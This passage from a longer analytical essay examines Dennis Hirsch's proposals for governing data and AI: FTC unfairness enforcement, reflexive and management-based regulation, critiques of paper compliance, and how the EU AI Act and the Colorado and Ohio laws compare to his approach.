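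Coons introduced the bill less than three weeks before that Congress ended, and it expired without becoming law. The Moritz College of Law credits Hirsch's article with helping to inspire the bill, but that does not mean its particular provisions came from him.

### Whether the FTC could enforce the standard

In the 1970s the FTC used its unfairness power aggressively, and critics accused the commissioners of banning whatever they personally disliked. At one point Congress refused to fund the agency, which had to close for several days. The FTC narrowed its definition of unfairness in 1980, and Congress wrote the three-part test into the statute in 1994. For years afterward the agency largely avoided using the power, then began using it again against companies with careless data security.

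One of those companies, the hotel group Wyndham, challenged the FTC after hackers broke into its systems three times. Wyndham argued that the unfairness authority did not cover data security and that the FTC could not punish companies without first publishing rules. A federal district court rejected both arguments in 2014, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2015, after Hirsch had finished his article. He reasoned that the FTC could treat harmful predictions the same way it treated weak data security. The comparison is fair on procedure, but few people defend weak security, whereas a lender can point to real benefits from predicting defaults.

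Discrimination raises a further legal problem. Selbst and Barocas (2022), in *Unfair Artificial Intelligence*, welcomed FTC action against biased AI because the agency can reach more kinds of companies, practices and harms than discrimination law does. But they had to answer two objections. One was that unfairness does not include discrimination, and the other was based on the major questions doctrine, under which agencies need clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. In 2023 a federal court in Texas relied on that doctrine to reject the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's attempt to treat discrimination as unfair under a similar statute. The ruling did not bind the FTC, but it gave companies a strong argument against using unfairness as Hirsch intended.

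Hirsch admitted that deciding one case at a time would leave companies unsure what the FTC considered unfair. He still preferred it to a general rule because the agency could learn as it went and adapt its decisions to each business. The Center for Growth and Opportunity (CGO), a research center at Utah State University, also favored individual cases in its *Public Interest Comment on the FTC Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance*, but because it thought competition already kept most companies in line. Hirsch's argument depends on the FTC bringing enough cases to build up useful precedents.

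That takes money and staff, and the FTC also has to enforce competition law and investigate ordinary fraud. The agency generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice. In 2021 the Supreme Court also stopped it from seeking refunds under the main provision it had used to win them in federal court, including in cases like CompuCredit's. A company might reasonably decide that a profitable but doubtful model was worth the risk.

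The FTC moved toward Hirsch's position for a time. EPIC's *FTC: Racially Biased AI Violates FTC Act* (2021) reported the agency's warning that year that selling or using racially biased algorithms could break the law. The FTC told companies, "Hold yourself accountable–or be ready for the FTC to do it for you." Under President Biden, according to *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), the FTC and the CFPB promoted a wider role for the laws against unfair practices. Lina Khan, who led the FTC in those years, later wrote with two former colleagues in *After Notice and Choice* that the agency's older reliance on self-regulation and consent had left the public vulnerable.

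The FTC's 2023 case against Rite Aid came close to what Hirsch had proposed. The pharmacy chain had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the system flagged innocent customers. The FTC called this unfair largely because Rite Aid had failed to test the system's accuracy, train its employees properly or monitor errors. The settlement barred the company from using the technology for security for five years. The agency was in effect penalizing poor data ethics management, but only after customers had suffered harm.

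The FTC changed course under President Trump. In December 2025 it canceled its 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The original complaint had rested partly on unfairness, but the new commission concluded that the complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened innovation. Other AI cases that year concerned deception, such as the FTC's claim that Workado exaggerated how accurately its software could detect AI-written text. Hirsch had valued the unfairness authority because the FTC could use it without a new law, but this also meant that new commissioners could stop using it without asking Congress.

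## Process requirements and the fit with US and EU AI law

The FTC acted against Rite Aid only after the company's facial recognition system had harmed customers, but a legislature can require companies to test such systems in advance. A process requirement is a legal duty to carry out a management step, such as an audit or an impact assessment, without dictating the result. Hirsch first argued for such laws in his work on pollution. He has since welcomed them for AI, though only in general terms.

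### Reflexive law

*Green Business and the Importance of Reflexive Law* (Hirsch, 2010) asked how law could encourage companies to do more for the environment than it requires. Some were already doing so and saving money. At 3M, ideas from employees led to almost 5,000 projects, which cut pollution by 2.2 billion pounds and costs by $1 billion. IKEA traced its wood to the source and evaluated each supplier's forestry.

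The leading theory of how to encourage such work came from Michael Porter, a Harvard business professor. Porter opposed rules that push companies toward a particular pollution-control technology, because they discourage innovation. He wanted government to specify the environmental result and let each company decide how to reach it.

Hirsch admired this theory but thought it would fail for much of what green companies did. A regulator that sets targets must predict how much pollution a company could prevent, then measure whether it succeeded. Doing this for 3M's thousands of small projects, each involving different wastes, would have cost far too much. Here Hirsch built on Cary Coglianese and David Lazer's 2003 work on "management-based regulation", which requires companies to plan for and manage their own risks.

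Hirsch argued that Porter had missed reflexive law, a term Hirsch took from the German social theorist Gunther Teubner. Reflexive law pushes companies to adopt a social goal as their own and work out how to pursue it. It may require them to publish information, consult outsiders or draw up plans, but they decide how to reduce pollution and by how much.

His main example was the Toxics Release Inventory. Federal law requires facilities that use toxic substances to report each year how much they released, and the EPA publishes the figures. Reporters and environmental groups use them to rank companies, which don't want to be near the top. Hirsch cited studies crediting the inventory with a 45% drop in toxic releases between 1988 and 1998.

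That is a large effect, although the facilities reported their own releases and other environmental rules also changed in that decade. The example is harder to apply to data because privacy harm has no unit like pounds of toxic chemicals. The inventory supports requiring publicity, but it provides little evidence on whether a duty to write plans or conduct assessments would work as well.

In *A Holistic Policy Agenda to Promote Green Business*, Hirsch (2012) recommended combining reflexive law with market incentives, technology rules and targets for results, rather than using it to replace other regulation. Both articles concerned only environmental policy.

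### Managing data like pollution

Hirsch brought the idea of self-management to data in *Big Data Sustainability* (Hirsch and King, 2015), an article he wrote with Jonathan King, a graduate in technology law. The article addressed companies rather than legislators. It began with inBloom, a nonprofit that had $100 million from the Gates Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation to help teachers personalize lessons. InBloom planned to collect up to 400 kinds of information about students, including disabilities and family violence. Parents feared that the records would follow their children into college and work. School districts and then states refused to share data, and inBloom shut down.

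According to Hirsch and King, factories had faced similar opposition and had learned to manage pollution better. At first, a company's environmental manager saw plans only when they were nearly finished and often had to send them back, so colleagues came to see the manager as an internal policeman. The usual remedy was equipment that captured pollution at the end of production, when it was too late to choose cleaner materials.

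Carmakers had a similar problem with defects. The statistician W. Edwards Deming argued that they should improve the whole production system to reduce defects, instead of fixing cars at the end of the line. Toyota adopted his ideas. Other companies later treated pollution as a kind of defect and developed environmental management systems, in which designers, production staff and environmental managers work together from the start.

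Hirsch and King proposed a "Big Data Management System" on the same model. A person responsible for privacy and discrimination would join each project team from the start. They preferred this to consumer review boards based on university ethics committees because they expected such boards to cause delay and resentment by judging projects at the end. They also thought the system suited software companies, which often release a basic product and improve it continually.

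The proposal is sensible, but the evidence for it came from pollution regulation. Someone who works on a team every day may also find it harder to stop a project than an outside board would. At inBloom, parents objected to the data collection itself, so a better process would have helped only if it had led the organization to collect much less.

Management systems commonly follow a cycle known as "plan-do-check-act", also associated with Deming. Hirsch and King did not set out a fixed list of steps, but a typical cycle might have worked like this at CompuCredit:

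1. Identify risks. Staff ask who could suffer if the scoring model counts marriage counseling against customers.
2. Set policy. The company decides which kinds of purchase its models may use.
3. Assign responsibility. One manager has the authority to delay a model that breaks the policy.
4. Train. Analysts learn to recognize a doubtful variable and whom to tell about it.
5. Audit. Someone outside the team checks which customers lost credit and whether the analysts followed the policy.
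6. Correct. The company changes the model, restores credit where appropriate and revises the policy before the cycle starts again.

A law could require all of these steps and still let CompuCredit penalize customers for marriage counseling, as long as the company considered the matter and recorded its reasons. Such a law would probably change company practice most at the later stages. In Hirsch's 2023 survey, most companies had tried to identify harms, but far fewer trained employees or measured their own performance.

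Hirsch's *Guide to Responsible AI Management* (2025) gives companies broader advice. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Responsible AI Management & CRAIG Webinar* (2025) describes it as a starting point for managers building their first program and says it covers structures, processes and culture. Hirsch wrote it with input from an expert group of practitioners and scholars. The structures and processes overlap with the cycle above, and a statute could require many of them. Culture is much harder to legislate, because a company can show a regulator the minutes of its ethics committee more easily than it can show that a junior engineer would feel safe telling the committee about a problem.

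### What Hirsch says about AI legislation

In a 2023 Ohio State News essay, *What is ‘ethical AI’ and how can companies achieve it?*, Hirsch and the philosopher Piers Turner drew on the interviews of 2017 to 2019 to explain why they would start with process. One manager had tried to turn human rights principles into questions for software developers and gave up after 34 pages. Managers had more success with procedures such as ethics committees, checklists for data scientists, advice from outside critics and algorithmic impact assessments, which examine a system's likely effects in advance.

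Hirsch and Turner wrote that laws would "ultimately" need to give companies substantive benchmarks as well as process requirements, and that experience with good procedures should help legislators write those benchmarks. This fits Hirsch's earlier argument that the FTC should judge whether particular uses of data are unfair. But under this approach, people may suffer harm while companies and legislators are still learning.

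The essay pointed to a New York City law that requires employers to have AI hiring tools audited for bias before using them. In an early study of the law, *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit. The researchers could not tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because it gave employers so much discretion over whether it covered their software. A process requirement that lets companies decide whether it applies to them may accomplish very little.

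Hirsch and Turner also criticized OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman had said that releasing ChatGPT would expose it to the real world and reveal misuses the company had not anticipated. They called this "treating human beings as guinea pigs in a risky experiment". When Altman asked the Senate for regulation in May 2023, they thought he had become more aware of the problem but was shifting too much responsibility to government.

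This criticism is in some tension with the 2015 article, which praised companies for launching a basic product and improving it as people used it. Hirsch and King also wanted the team to consider privacy and discrimination before the launch, so the two positions are compatible if a company looks hard for likely harms first. But no review will find every misuse of a general-purpose chatbot, and neither work settles how much a developer must know before releasing one. Altman's request for regulation is also easier to defend than the essay allows, since a company that takes costly precautions alone may lose business to one that does not.

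In the preface to *Business Data Ethics*, Hirsch and colleagues called it "a positive development" that new laws required impact assessments, audits or stakeholder engagement. They added that law is "rarely sufficient", because any set of rules is limited and the technology changes quickly. In the report on the 2023 survey, Hirsch and colleagues also warned that responsible AI management would not make government regulation redundant.

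Ohio State University goes slightly further in its summary of the survey and suggests that the findings should interest "policymakers making the case for RAIM requirements". The reasoning is that companies will more readily accept a duty that also benefits them. But the survey recorded what managers of existing programs believed, and a company that sets up a program only because the law requires it may benefit less.

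### Compliance on paper

Ari Waldman, a law professor who studies how companies respond to privacy law, doubts that such duties protect people. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), Waldman argued that companies answer vague privacy laws with policies, training sessions, assessments and records that look like compliance but may do little for their customers. Lawyers, privacy staff and software vendors come to treat the paperwork as what the law requires, and regulators and courts may then accept it as proof of compliance. Waldman was extending work by the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who found a similar pattern in employers' responses to civil rights law. Hirsch's own research lends this some support, since it found that Dutch private investigators often broke the privacy code they had helped write.

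Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), defend management-based regulation for AI. They argue that AI is too varied, and changes too fast, for officials to write fixed rules for most of it. A ban on using race as a variable, for example, may fail because a model can infer much the same information from zip codes, and the ban could also stop developers from checking for bias. They would instead require companies to identify possible harms, adopt procedures to reduce them and keep their plans up to date. Regulators and outside auditors could review the records.

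Coglianese and Crum give as one example a self-driving car that killed a woman crossing a dark Arizona road in 2018. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not determine what she was, while the human monitor was allegedly watching television on a phone. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have called for more testing at night. That is plausible only if the reviewer knew enough to ask and the company had to respond.

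Coglianese and Crum's better evidence comes from other industries. They cite research that found less toxic air pollution in states that required factories to plan how to prevent it. Other research found fewer foodborne illnesses after food companies had to analyze and control the hazards in their production. These findings are evidence against the claim that planning duties produce only paperwork. But inspectors can test meat for bacteria and researchers can count illnesses, while neither has an equally good way to count the people whom companies have manipulated or unfairly rejected using algorithms. Coglianese and Crum themselves say that good results are "never guaranteed".

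The disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Coglianese and Crum accept fixed rules where the right response is clear, such as requiring a chatbot to mention a crisis hotline when someone asks about self-harm. If a company's AI had caused trouble before, they would also let regulators demand more frequent monitoring or approve the company's plan. Waldman's objection is strongest against a law that only requires the company to have the right documents, and weaker if an independent auditor examines how the system treats people and a regulator can act on the findings.

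### The EU AI Act

Hirsch has discussed AI statutes mainly as signs of where regulation is heading. He directs a program that runs the Ohio Data Ethics Working Group (2025), in which companies compare how they manage AI. In the group's 2023–24 report, he noted that the EU had passed its AI Act and called Colorado's similar law "a likely harbinger of things to come". He did not evaluate either law in the report, and the group takes no positions on public policy. Any comparison between the laws' provisions and his earlier proposals is therefore an inference.

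The EU Act requires a "continuous iterative process" of risk management for high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants. Developers must identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, address them, and watch for new ones after release. This closely resembles the management cycle Hirsch and King recommended. The Act also contains fixed rules, as Coglianese and Crum point out. It bans certain uses, such as some kinds of social scoring, and sets requirements for training data. It thus combines several kinds of regulation, as Hirsch recommended for pollution.

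The Act also has something like a safe harbor. If a company follows an official European technical standard, regulators presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Like the Dutch codes, this gives a company more certainty about what a broad law requires, but here standards organizations write the details. Companies can more easily afford to send experts to those organizations than consumer groups can, so Hirsch's concern about who takes part applies too.

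The Act provides for codes of practice for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and developers can use these codes to show compliance. Independent experts drafted the first code with comments from companies, researchers and civil society groups. That gave outsiders an earlier role than most had in the Netherlands, where industry wrote the first draft. The code covers models with many uses, whereas Hirsch wanted each privacy code to deal with a single industry.

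Companies have not yet had to meet the high-risk duties. The EU postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). It did so partly because the technical standards were late. Like the Dutch regulator, the EU has had trouble adding detail to a general law quickly.

Even when the duties apply, many developers of high-risk systems will be able to certify their own compliance, whereas Hirsch recommended independent audits for American privacy codes. Compared with his approach, the Act relies heavily on regulators to find companies that document risk management but do little of it.

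### Colorado and Ohio

Colorado's 2024 act, as passed, came closer to combining the tools that Hirsch recommended for data. It required companies to use reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating unlawfully in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Companies that used AI for these decisions had to run a risk management program and complete regular impact assessments. If they met the act's requirements, a court would presume that they had used reasonable care. A company that found and corrected a violation could also defend itself by showing that it followed a recognized risk management framework.

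The act therefore set a substantive standard, required management steps and gave companies some legal credit for taking them. But its duty of care covered only discrimination against legally protected groups. CompuCredit could have kept penalizing customers for marriage counseling unless the practice hurt such a group. The unfairness test Hirsch favored would at least have let the FTC consider other harms to customers.

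Colorado postponed the act from February to June 2026. Before it took effect, the legislature replaced it with a narrower law. The new law dropped the required risk programs and impact assessments and relied more on notices, explanations and human review. The replacement counts against Hirsch's prediction that more laws like the original act would follow. It also moved the state back toward informing individuals, which Hirsch considers inadequate for predictive systems.

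Under Ohio House Bill 628, a company could choose to have an independent verifier assess its AI and, in return, gain a rebuttable presumption, which holds in court until the other side disproves it. Like the privacy safe harbors Hirsch proposed, the bill would reward companies that volunteer for outside review, but Hirsch wanted Congress to pass binding privacy duties first.

The effect of the presumption would depend largely on how strict the verifiers were, as with auditors for privacy codes. If they were lenient, it would protect companies that had merely produced the kind of paperwork Waldman criticizes. An injured person could still try to rebut the presumption by proving that the company had managed its AI badly, but would need evidence about the system, most of which the company would hold.
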